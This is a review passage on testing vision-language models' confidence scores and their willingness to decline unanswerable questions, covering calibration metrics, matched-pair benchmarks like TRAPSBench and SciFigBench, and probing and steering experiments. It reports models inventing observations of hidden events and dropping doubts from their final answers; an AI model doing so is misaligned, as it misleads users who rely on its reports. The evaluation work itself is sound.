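If "dark" had a probability of 0.80 and "red" then had 0.75, the score is 0.60. Longer answers tend to score lower because they multiply more numbers below 1. A tester can correct for this with the geometric mean, here √0.60 = 0.77. (Its inverse, 1.29, is the answer's perplexity.)

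For the self-check, the tester shows the model the image, the question and its answer, then asks whether the answer is correct, yes or no. The score is

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

With probabilities of 0.56 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", it comes to 0.80.

To get a stated confidence, the tester prompts the model to give a percentage with its answer, such as "90%". To get an agreement score, the tester runs the question several times and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten answers are "dark red", two are "orange" and one is "brown", the score is 0.70.

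| Source | Score for "dark red" | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.60 | Token probabilities | None |
| Self-check | 0.80 | Token probabilities | One more request |
| Stated confidence | 90% | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement | 0.70 | Text only, with answers that can vary | Nine more runs |

Measuring agreement between free-text answers also requires a rule for which answers match, since "maroon" and "dark red" may mean the same thing. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) uses a small language model to group answers by meaning.

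The choice often depends on the tester's access to the model. The Gemini models in *VLM-UQBench* allowed only scores based on repeated sampling, and GPT-6 models return no token probabilities when reasoning is on. A tester can still estimate the self-check score by running the self-check many times, but that removes its cost advantage.

### What reasoning does to each score

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested every source except stated percentages. Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B answered once directly and once after an instruction to think step by step. The paper also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason.

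The four datasets were Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming breeds), OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge), MathVista (visual mathematics) and MMMU-Pro-Vision (college questions that appear inside the image). Agreement was measured over ten samples per item. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for the 8B model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. Each cell lists the ratios for direct answers, step-by-step answers and the Thinking version, in that order.

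| Dataset | Token probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.71, 0.23, 0.12 | 0.71, 0.31, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.22 |
| OK-VQA | 0.53, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.47, 0.44, 0.19 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.45, 0.12, 0.36 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.43, 0.46 |
| MathVista | 0.43, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.47, 0.56, 0.29 | 0.35, 0.68, 0.77 |

On MathVista, the model's accuracy rose from 63.6% with direct answers to 70.4% with step-by-step reasoning, and the Thinking version reached 80.3%. Over the same three conditions, token probability became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and it was useless for the Thinking version. The published accuracies and AUGRC scores imply AUROCs of about 0.67, 0.61 and 0.47, where 0.50 is random.

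The other models followed the same pattern. Across the 16 pairings of four models with four datasets, token probability ranked answers better than agreement in all 16 when the models answered directly, but agreement ranked them better in 15 when they reasoned step by step. Reasoning also improved the rankings from agreement in all 12 pairings that did not involve pets. On the pet photographs it made them worse for every model, perhaps because naming a breed depends on recognising it and reasoning adds little.

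Reasoning also changed which confidence score was best calibrated. Token probability had the lowest expected calibration error in 13 of the 16 combinations without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest in 13 of the 16 with reasoning. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, reasoning raised the error of token probability from 0.047 to 0.200. The model's accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%, so the confidence scores themselves must have become worse.

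Welch and colleagues recommend agreement for models that reason, but it takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 1,370 tokens of reasoning per MathVista question, so ten runs used nearly 14,000. The self-check deserves more attention than they give it. With step-by-step reasoning, it ranked answers better than agreement in 7 of the 16 combinations and took roughly as much compute as two runs. It was less dependable with the Thinking version, where agreement ranked answers better on three of the four datasets.

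### Why token probabilities become too high

Welch and colleagues' explanation is that a reasoning trace commits the model to an answer, right or wrong, before the model writes that answer. They call this implicit answer conditioning.

Suppose 70% of a model's possible traces conclude "dark red", 20% "orange" and 10% "brown", and the model gives the conclusion of each trace a probability of 0.98. Any single run will then produce a confidence score of 0.98, even if its answer is "brown". Comparing the answers from ten runs will reveal the disagreement, but averaging their token probabilities won't, because every one of them is 0.98.

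Several observations fit this account. On MathVista, confidence in the eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate whether the trace ended correctly or incorrectly. Final answers that were mentioned more often in a trace also received a higher probability, even when they were wrong. Trace length doesn't explain this effect, since longer traces tended to have lower confidence.

The masking test is more direct. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA items for which Qwen3-VL-8B's trace contained its final answer. They masked every mention of the answer in the trace, kept the final answer itself fixed and recalculated its probability. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens.

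| Prediction rejection ratio of token probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| After the full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| After the trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| After the trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Masking recovered almost all of the lost ranking quality on OK-VQA but only about a fifth on MathVista. A trace containing "3 × 4" implies 12 without stating it, so the model may remain committed to an answer even when that answer is masked. Masking can also damage the calculation, as the poor result with random masking suggests. The explanation is therefore well supported for short factual answers and plausible but less well supported for mathematics.

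### Stated confidence in models that reason with images

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* They asked models to reason step by step, answer, and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can use images within their reasoning, generally had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | ECE | MathVision accuracy | ECE |
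|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

Accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference. On MMMU-Pro, o4-mini was slightly less accurate than o1, which reasons in text, but had a lower error.

Both findings can hold because they concern different scores. A token probability after a reasoning trace measures how predictable the answer has become. A stated percentage is a separate prediction that the model writes after answering, and training can make it track accuracy even if the answer's tokens are nearly certain. The studies also made different comparisons. Welch and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, while Xuan and colleagues compared different models that had all been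 told to reason, so the results from Xuan and colleagues can't show how reasoning changed any one model's confidence.

They also can't show that reasoning with images caused the better calibration. The group consists of two closed models from one company, which differ from the others in many undisclosed ways. The MathVista results need particular caution because all ten models in the main comparison, from a 7-billion-parameter model to o3, scored between 42.6% and 50.0%. Such a narrow range may mean that the scoring marked many correct answers wrong, which would make every model look overconfident.

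A model's stated confidence may be well calibrated and still have little to do with the reasoning before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) swapped in a different version of a model's image description, reasoning or answer and found that the stated confidence often hardly changed. Training models to be better calibrated made this more common. In one example, such a model's reasoning contained repeated doubts and corrections, but it then gave a wrong answer with high confidence. A tester who wants confidence to reflect the quality of the reasoning has to test for that separately, for example by replacing sound reasoning with flawed reasoning and checking whether the confidence changes.

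### Separating what the model saw from how it reasoned

A single percentage doesn't reveal whether a model doubts its reading of the image or its reasoning. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to describe the image and state a visual confidence v, then reason and state a reasoning confidence r. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

If v is 0.4 and r is 0.9, the result is 0.55, which is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average of 0.65 is. If r is the chance that the reasoning is right given a correct description, the probability that both stages are right is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, not 0.55. The formula combines the two scores cautiously, and training has to make the result match accuracy.

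Training a model to state its visual confidence normally requires labels marking each description as correct or incorrect. Xiao and colleagues had no such labels, so they built a substitute score. They masked 80% of the image and measured how much the model's token probabilities for the description changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They combined this with a measure of how concentrated the token probabilities were, and rewarded the model for stating a visual confidence that matched this score. A model that confidently misreads the image can still score high.

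Across 13 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B's average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. Its accuracy also rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, so part of the fall in ECE came from better answers. The strongest earlier training method is a fairer comparison because its accuracy was similar, at 70.4%. It had an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694. The 8B model's ECE fell to 0.071, but its starting ECE is unclear because the paper's text gives 0.204 while the individual benchmark results average 0.401.

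Asking for two scores did little by itself. When Xiao and colleagues added the split to the earlier method but left out the visual reward, ECE only fell from 0.167 to 0.164, and AUROC got slightly worse. Rewarding visual confidence lowered ECE to 0.121, and penalising visually uncertain tokens more heavily in wrong responses lowered it to 0.098.

They also removed the images from DynaMath, a mathematics benchmark. The trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The larger drop is a useful improvement, although the training had already rewarded the model for responding to a mostly hidden image.

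Xuan and colleagues tried a similar separation without training. They prompted the model for a description and its confidence in that description, then for an answer and a final confidence. On IsoBench, which presents the same problems as images or text, InternVL3-78B's ECE with images fell from 0.412 to 0.331.

### Combining token and stated confidence

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines token probabilities with the model's stated confidence to score answers to multiple-choice questions. A logistic regression takes five features: the chosen option's token probability, the stated confidence, how closely those two agree, the gap between the two most probable options, and how concentrated the probabilities are. The weights cannot be negative, so increasing a feature never lowers the score. A final shift makes average confidence equal accuracy without changing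 how the answers rank by confidence.

For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, ECE was 0.514 for token probability, 0.419 for stated confidence and 0.024 for the combined score. However, the combined score's AUROC was 0.605, worse than the 0.704 for stated confidence alone. Across the study's seven models and six benchmarks, the combined score usually improved calibration, but its effect on AUROC was mixed.

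Neither token probabilities nor stated confidence was consistently better alone. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on MMBench, a general benchmark, compared with 0.46 for stated confidence. On MMMU-Pro, token probabilities had 0.57 and stated confidence had 0.72. A tester with enough labelled questions should therefore compare the two sources on the intended task. The combined method needs those labels anyway, and the tester should fit its weights and final shift on questions that are not used for scoring.

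### How the prompt changes the score

Question wording and option order can affect a model's confidence as well as its answers. Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, tested GPT-4o on 1,000 images from each of two datasets. For each question, they had the model pick one of four descriptions, two of which were correct. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is low when one option has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly across the options.

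| How they obtained the entropy | AUROC on VL-Checklist | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| Same prompt, ten runs | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Ten rephrasings | 0.778 | 0.644 |
| Ten option orders | 0.784 | 0.630 |
| Ten sets of option labels | 0.767 | 0.641 |
| All three kinds of change, 30 runs | 0.812 | 0.659 |

Repeating one prompt helped little because GPT-4o was answering directly, so each run calculated almost the same option probabilities. A reasoning model writes a new trace on every run, so repeating the prompt can reveal disagreement. This result therefore need not conflict with Welch and colleagues' results. Resizing, rotating or adding noise to the images gave smaller gains than changing the text.

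Liu and colleagues also found that a single prompt made GPT-4o look most overconfident on questions where it was least sure. This is partly a result of averaging across prompts. If one prompt gives two options 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%, the average is an even split, which has higher entropy than either prompt alone. Comparing a single prompt with the average still identifies questions where the wording determines the answer, which a confidence score from one prompt would miss.

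Questions with two correct descriptions cause another problem. If a model gives each correct option 45% and a wrong one 10%, only about 45% of its answers will match the most common one, although 90% are right. Agreement and entropy work best when a question has one correct answer. Otherwise, a tester should count all the valid answers as one group when checking the score.

Stated confidence depends on how the tester asks for it. Xuan and colleagues asked models for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, then took the most confident answer. On IsoBench, this lowered InternVL3-78B's ECE from 0.412 to 0.369 but raised o4-mini's from 0.110 to 0.130. Their standard prompt also includes a sample response with a confidence of 80%, which a model might copy. A tester can check for this by changing the sample to 30%, and can check whether the scale affects the result by asking for a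 number from 1 to 5 on the same items.

Even the self-check has this problem. In their main text, Welch and colleagues describe asking the model whether the answer is correct, but in their full prompt they ask whether it is confident in the answer. A model could reasonably reply "no" to the second question about an answer it rates as probably correct. Evaluators also need a rule for missing scores. Dang and colleagues recorded 50 out of 100 whenever a model left out its confidence, which treats a formatting failure as doubt. It is better to report how often scores are missing.

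### Scores that stay high when the answer is wrong

Models often state confidence near the top of the scale. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites earlier work in which most stated scores fell between 80 and 100. On MMBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave many of its wrong answers the highest possible confidence. A threshold can't separate answers with tied scores, so a tester should check the distribution of scores before choosing a threshold, and use another source of confidence scores if most of them are the same.

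Agreement is a poor confidence score when every sample makes the same mistake. A model that expects dogs to have four legs may answer "four" on all ten runs for a five-legged dog, and more runs will make the score more precise without correcting the mistake. Without reasoning, Gemma3-4B was right on 18.6% of the MMMU-Pro-Vision questions and agreement had an ECE of 0.752, which implies that its samples agreed about 94% of the time on average. With reasoning, ECE fell to 0.542, which is still very high.

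A tester can look for shared errors by collecting the items on which all ten samples agree and checking how many are wrong. Altered images with known answers are especially useful for this. Rewording the question or cropping the image may make the samples disagree. If they still agree, the tester needs evidence from outside the model, such as a person's reading of the image.

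## Testing whether a model declines when the evidence is missing

With a confidence score, the user decides which answers to reject. A model can also decline to answer by saying that the image does not show enough to answer the question. Tests with no image cover the extreme case. More often, the image lacks the one detail the question needs, such as the price on a tag that is partly covered by a thumb.

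Suppose a tester photographs 50 price tags twice, once with the price visible and once with it covered, and asks a model for the price in each photograph. A model that always declines scores 50 out of 100 because it is right about every covered tag. A model that never declines can get the same score by reading every visible price correctly. A model that reads prices perfectly but declines at random half the time also scores 50 on average. The tester therefore needs to report not only the total score but also whether the model declines more often when the price is covered.

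### Matched videos from a simulator

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used a physics simulator to build 1,404 matched pairs, each with one answerable and one unanswerable item.

| Kind of pair | Number | What makes one item unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked view | 202 | A wall or other object hides the outcome |
| Cut short | 500 | The video ends before a chaotic motion settles, such as a tumbling die |
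| Impossible question, blocked-view scenes | 202 | The video is complete, but the question asks for a detail it can't show |
| Impossible question, cut-short scenes | 500 | The video is complete, but the question has a false premise |

In the chaotic scenes, tiny differences in the starting position change the result, so a viewer can't predict the ending from the beginning. One of the impossible questions is "What is the weight of the red color?"

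Earlier benchmarks used still images. According to Pramono and colleagues, CertainlyUncertain creates pairs of answerable and unanswerable examples by painting over part of a photograph. They say this can leave traces, and that computing the benchmark's score requires the model's token probabilities. MM-UPD sorts unsolvable multiple-choice questions into categories, but *VLM-UQBench* lists it among benchmarks that compare groups of items rather than matched versions of the same item.

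A simulator leaves no editing traces, but a model could still use a wall or an early ending as a cue to decline. For example, it could decline whenever a video stops suddenly, even if the outcome was already clear. To test for this, evaluators could add answerable videos in which a wall hides nothing relevant, or which stop suddenly after the outcome is settled.

People also need to check simulated pairs. The team reviewed the original 226 blocked-view pairs and found that they used only 147 different answerable clips and that some questions did not match their videos. They corrected 22 pairs, discarded 24 and tested the models again. Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Qwen3-VL Instruct as the top model, although changes to the models in the months between tests may have contributed.

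### Deriving the score

Let *r* be the share of unanswerable items on which the model declines (abstention recall) and *f* the share of answerable items on which it declines (false abstention). The difference *r* − *f*, called Youden's J, is zero for a model that declines without regard to the evidence, because it declines equally often on both kinds of item.

On its own, the difference would give full marks to a model that declines at the right times but misreads every legible price. The Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS) therefore multiplies it by *a*, the model's accuracy on the answerable items, and treats a negative difference as zero:

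PECS = a × max(0, r − f)

A model scores 0 if it always declines (*a* = 0, *r* = *f* = 1), never declines (*r* = *f* = 0) or decides by coin toss (*r* = *f* = 0.5). Only a perfect model scores 1. Declining an answerable question lowers the score by raising *f*, and also by lowering *a* if the model would have answered correctly.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no mention of declining in the prompt.

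| Kind of pair | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked view | 73.9% | 44.1% | 2.6% | 0.306 |
| Impossible question, blocked-view scenes | 76.6% | 40.8% | 2.5% | 0.293 |
| Cut short | 53.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 0.222 |
| Impossible question, cut-short scenes | 49.7% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.347 |
| Average | 63.4% | 49.4% | 1.55% | 0.292 |

For the cut-short videos, PECS is 0.533 × (0.427 − 0.010) = 0.222. Applying the formula to the averages in the last row gives 0.634 × (0.494 − 0.0155) = 0.303, slightly more than the reported 0.292. The reported score averages the four PECS values, and an average of products is lower than the product of the averages when the two factors move in opposite directions, as they do here. Gemini's accuracy was lowest on the set where it was best at telling when to decline.

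(These averages rest on 1,354 pairs, since the models never answered 50 of the impossible questions.)

PECS does not show how often a model handles both halves of the same pair correctly. Given its average accuracy and recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash could have got both right on 13% to 49% of pairs. A tester who keeps the individual results can report the actual share, which is the robust accuracy used for other matched items.

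### What counts as declining

Three judge models read each reply and decided by majority vote whether it declined to answer. All three agreed on at least 88% of replies in every set. Their instructions count a reply such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to go left" as an answer, so a model gets no credit for admitting doubt if it still guesses. This rule suits a robot that will act on the answer, but a person might prefer a guess with a warning to "I don't know".

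The instructions also count "neither" as declining when a question offers two choices. For one scene, the model must say whether a ball ends up in the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else. Pramono and colleagues cite Qwen3-VL Instruct's reply that the ball "will not enter either bin" as a correct hesitation, but it reads more like a prediction that the ball will end up somewhere else. Judges should have separate labels for "I can't tell" and "none of these".

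### Telling the model that it may decline

The study tested 16 models and model settings, all older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, with three prompts. The standard prompt describes the model as part of a robot, states that accuracy and efficiency are critical, and instructs the model to give a final answer. The guided prompt adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" rather than guess if the evidence is insufficient. The third prompt asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate JSON fields.

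| Model | Recall, standard → guided | False abstention, standard → guided | PECS, standard → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% | 0.064 → 0.400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% → 47% | 0.8% → 2.2% | 0.141 → 0.296 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |
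| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |

Accuracy on the answerable videos changed by less than three points for each of these six. The structured record had a smaller and less consistent effect, raising PECS for ten of the 16 models and lowering it for the other six.

The prompt can change which model scores higher. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model, beats GPT-5 under the standard prompt, but GPT-5 scores nearly twice as high under the guided one.

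### Ignorance or a habit of answering

A low PECS has at least two possible causes. The model may fail to detect that the evidence is missing, or it may detect this and answer anyway. For example, a model might internally rate how likely each question is to be unanswerable and decline only when the rating is above some cut-off. If the cut-off is very high, recall will be low even when the ratings perfectly separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

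Gemini 3.1 Pro's low recall seems to come mostly from a tendency to answer. On the cut-short videos, the added sentence raised its recall from 16.9% to 91.9%, while false abstention rose only from 0.2% to 2.6%. The sentence contains no information about any video, so the model must have been able to tell most of the pairs apart. But it may not have done so under the standard prompt, because the added sentence could also have made it check the evidence more carefully.

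Gemma's gain is less impressive because its false abstention rose by 23 points while its recall rose by 33. Much of the change therefore came from declining more often whether or not the evidence was missing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's recall on the cut-short videos rose only from 1.4% to 6.1%. The model may be unable to detect that the evidence is missing, or its tendency to answer may be too strong for a one-sentence instruction to change.

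Some of the answerable items may also be too hard for the models. In an earlier run, they averaged 25.5% when identifying the colour of a die's top face, where guessing among six colours would give 16.7%. A model that can't read the die in the complete video has good reason to decline, but PECS counts this as a false abstention. A tester should report such scenes separately.

When the models failed to decline, they usually invented evidence. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 such failures for each of six models and found a made-up observation in 87–99% of them. In one case, the video completely hid an object's motion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object entering, hitting a wall and bouncing back, and gave times for the entry and the collision.

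Reasoning did not consistently help. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more unanswerable items with reasoning on than with it off (49% vs. 34%), but the reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL declined fewer than the non-reasoning version (29% vs. 38%). About a quarter of the Qwen reasoning traces in the sampled failures included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

For a claim about a product, the main result should come from the prompt the product will use. The guided result shows how much a simple prompt change could improve it. For a general comparison of models, the tester should publish both the guided and unguided results, with recall and false abstention shown separately. The guided score alone would make GPT-5 look cautious, although it declined only 10% of the time without guidance.

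### Signals inside the network

Pramono and colleagues also trained probes on the internal states of three open-weight models to separate answerable from unanswerable items. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of pair separated them perfectly from the first layer, but it could do this just by detecting the wall. Training on one kind of pair and testing on another was a more useful test.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, these transfers gave AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.91. When the researchers used only the unanswerable items that the model had answered instead of declining, along with their matched partners, the range was 0.51 to 0.88. They picked the best of 37 layers using the test labels, which makes the figures somewhat too high, but most are far enough above chance to suggest that the network carries information about missing evidence that its answers don't reflect.

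To test whether such a signal can affect behaviour, they averaged the internal states for unanswerable items and subtracted the average for answerable ones. They then steered each model by adding the resulting vector to one layer when it was given questions about complete videos, and subtracting the vector when it was given unanswerable questions. The table shows how often each model declined before and after steering.

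| Model and prompt | Answerable items, vector added | Unanswerable items, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, guided | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, standard | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, guided | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, standard | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, guided | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

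The researchers conclude that the models' main problem is expressing uncertainty, not detecting it. They suggest that in Qwen, the standard prompt blocks a signal of uncertainty that the guided prompt lets through. The standard prompt blocked it only partly in Gemma and not at all in LLaVA.

The steering results show only that the vector influences whether the models decline. Both changes made the models worse, because they declined questions they could have answered and answered questions they should have declined. A general tendency to say "I don't know" would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and point to the transfers between kinds of pair as evidence against it.

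The signal also varies with the kind of missing evidence. In Qwen, a vector from the blocked-view pairs raised the rate of declining to answer from 18% to 90% on complete chaotic videos, but a vector from the cut-short pairs raised it only from 0% to 2% on unblocked scenes.

The Qwen result has a further problem. In the steering experiment, the model declined 76% of the cut-short videos under the guided prompt before any steering, but in the corrected benchmark it declined 7.8%. The questions and the model's settings had changed between the runs, and the team could not repeat the steering on the corrected set. For Qwen3-VL-8B as finally tested, it remains unclear whether permission to decline lets the internal signal have much effect on its answers.

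### Impossible questions and missing visual evidence

Models usually declined impossible questions more often than questions whose visual evidence was missing. In the original evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 54.6% of the impossible questions about the chaotic scenes but only 6.5% of the cut-short videos. The median model declined impossible questions about four times as often as cut-short videos. Some ratios are much larger, but they can be misleading when the lower rate is close to zero. The largest, 197 for GPT-5 with medium reasoning, compares 14.6% with about 0.1%.

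In the corrected blocked-view pairs, 14 of the 16 models still declined impossible questions more often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined slightly more often when something blocked the view.

These comparisons don't isolate vision from language, because the defects also differ in how obvious they are. For example, people can tell that a colour has no weight without watching the video. Obviousness also mattered among the visual items. In the original evaluation, models declined 27.0% of the time in three scenes with an explicit hiding place, such as a tunnel that two balls enter, and 4.9% of the time in the other blocked-view scenes. A tester could ask people to judge the same items, then compare visual and verbal defects that people notice equally often.

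### Blurred labels and false claims about charts

A missing detail doesn't always make a question unanswerable. If the labels on an axis read 10, 20, a blur and 40, the model should infer 30. If the blur covers the name of a company, it should say that it can't read the name. Oamen and colleagues tested both cases in SciFigBench, which uses 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers. They distinguish three behaviours:

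- Admittance is acknowledging that a blurred label is unreadable when nothing else in the chart reveals it (228 charts).
- Inductance is working out a blurred label from the rest of the chart (215 charts).
- Resistance is rejecting false or unsupported claims, in 750 questions and in 100 captions that each contain two or three errors.

The misleading questions mention something that isn't in the chart, state a wrong value, or ask for information the chart doesn't give. One asks how a result compares with a benchmark line that the chart doesn't have.

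| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of chart descriptions, out of 100 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Admits that a label is unreadable, when asked about it | 8% | 71% |
| Admits it in an open description | 23% | 59% |
| Attempted answers that are right, when context reveals the label | 59% | 66% |
| Resistance to misleading questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Resistance to altered captions, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

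GPT-5.2 and Gemini describe charts about equally well, but GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer to 96% of the questions about unreadable labels. It reported that labels were unreadable more often in open descriptions, perhaps because a direct question calls for a direct answer. It resisted false captions as well as Gemini did but was less resistant to misleading questions, especially those that stated a wrong value (a resistance of 0.75, against 0.91 for Gemini).

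The admittance and resistance scores come from different prompts. The questions about blurred labels gave no hint that anything was wrong, while the prompt for misleading questions told the model to say clearly if something was absent from the figure. GPT-5.2's admittance score of 8% is therefore closer to a standard-prompt result, and its resistance score of 0.81 is closer to a guided one.

The inductance score is the share of attempted answers that were right, so it leaves out false abstention. A model could still score well after declining most of the labels that were readable from context. Gemini's 71% would be less impressive if the model also declined many questions it could have answered by inference. A tester should report how often each model declines on both kinds of blur, as PECS requires.

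### How far to trust the chart results

Across all eight models, description quality is closely related to behaviour, and models with better descriptions generally behaved better, despite the contrast between the two leading models. The rank correlation of description quality is 0.83 with admittance and 0.95 with resistance and inductance. Oamen and colleagues write that values below 0.70 would suggest distinct abilities, and none of theirs is that low. For admittance under direct questions alone, the published percentages give a correlation of about 0.71. GPT-5.2 is a large exception that a tester would miss by relying on the trend.

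GPT-4o was used at nearly every stage, to write the misleading questions and captions, propose which labels to blur and grade the replies. People reviewed the questions and the blurred labels. When Mistral Large 3 wrote the misleading material for 50 charts instead, the three models tested ranked in the same order, and GPT-5.2's resistance to the misleading questions rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

Published checks of GPT-4o as a grader cover descriptions and reasoning answers, but not the blurred-label replies behind the most striking result. People found invented content in 30 of 120 descriptions, and GPT-4o flagged only two of those 30. Blurred-label replies are easier to grade because the grader has the hidden label, but a tester should still have people grade a sample.

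A figure caption gives Gemini's admittance as 90%, but the table, abstract and main text all give 71%. The 71% value is safer to use, and it doesn't change the contrast with GPT-5.2.

### Finding the source of the uncertainty

A user who gets "I can't tell" also needs to know what to do next, for example after photographing a medicine bottle and asking about the dose.

| What is wrong | Source | Helpful reply |
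|---|---|---|
| The photograph is out of focus | Image | Take another photograph |
| The question is "Is it a nice one?" | Text | Say what you want to know |
| The picture is clear but shows two bottles | Mismatch between the two | Say which bottle you mean |
| The picture is clear but shows the back of the bottle | Mismatch between the two | Turn the bottle round |

*VLM-UQBench* has labelled examples of each source. Its core is 600 photographs with questions, all taken from VizWiz, a collection made by blind people. One group of 150 items is clear, and three more groups of 150 have a problem in the image, the text or the match between them. Five people had marked reasons why answers to each item might differ. An item went into the image group, for example, only if at least four of them blamed image quality and few blamed the question. Three experts then reviewed the selection.

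The benchmark tests numerical uncertainty scores, not whether models decline. Results depended heavily on the model. A score based on how much sampled answers differed in meaning separated problem items from clear ones with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 for Qwen-VL but only 0.62 to 0.73 for LLaVA. Qwen-VL's self-check score was worse than random at detecting image and text problems, with AUROCs of 0.27 and 0.26.

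Each AUROC here compares one problem group with the clear items, so a high value shows that the score can detect a problem, but not that it can distinguish a blurred photograph from a vague question. To test that, a tester can ask the model why it declined and compare its reason with the label. A model that always gives the photograph as its reason would fail on the text and mismatch groups.

The benchmark also damages clean items in controlled ways. Blurring simulated scenes made Qwen-VL wrong on 64.7% of the object-property questions it had previously answered correctly. Changes in its uncertainty scores did not reliably show which answers had become wrong, so an automatic threshold would have missed many of these errors. These are old models, but the same check is easy to run on new ones.

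### Images that fit no category

Many applications use a model to sort images into fixed categories. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) tests models on images that belong to none of the categories and on images that are too unclear to place.

One experiment mixed images from ten everyday categories with images from outside them. It measured precision, the share of rejected images that were from outside the categories, and recall, the share of outside images that the model rejected. A second experiment added increasing amounts of noise to 1,000 photographs and measured accuracy on the images that the model still classified. That accuracy should be read alongside the rejection rate, because a model could reach 100% by classifying only the easiest photograph.

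As in *TRAPSBench*, allowing models to decline made a large difference. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), the preprint of the same study, describes a test in which a small Qwen model had to classify a heart trace as normal or abnormal. The model labelled a picture of random lines a normal heartbeat. When the prompt also allowed "unknown", the model identified that the picture wasn't a heart trace. On noisy everyday photographs, a similar instruction raised accuracy on the images the models classified, and the models rejected more images as the noise increased.

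The wording of a rejection also matters. When given a very noisy photograph of a cat, GPT-4o-mini answered without prompting that none of the categories applied, although "cat" was one of them. This answer avoided a wrong label but was still false, whereas "unknown" would have been correct.

Allowing models to decline did not solve the problem for specialist images. Models classifying galaxies by shape lacked the knowledge to recognise which images were ambiguous. Wang and Nalisnick propose finding such cases without labelled data by asking a model to describe the same image several times. Descriptions of a noisy photograph varied widely, which suggests that the model will decline when allowed to. Descriptions of a galaxy hardly varied, even though human annotators disagreed about its spiral arms.

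Similar descriptions can therefore mean either that an image is clear or that the model has missed the ambiguity. To distinguish between these cases in a specialist field, a tester needs some images that experts have already marked as ambiguous.

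## Testing for social bias with matched images

A photograph of a stranger doesn't show what they earn, so a model asked to estimate their salary should usually decline. Many models answer anyway, and a tester can check whether their answers depend on the stranger's apparent social group. Ordinary photographs of different groups work poorly for this test because they also differ in clothing, setting and image quality.

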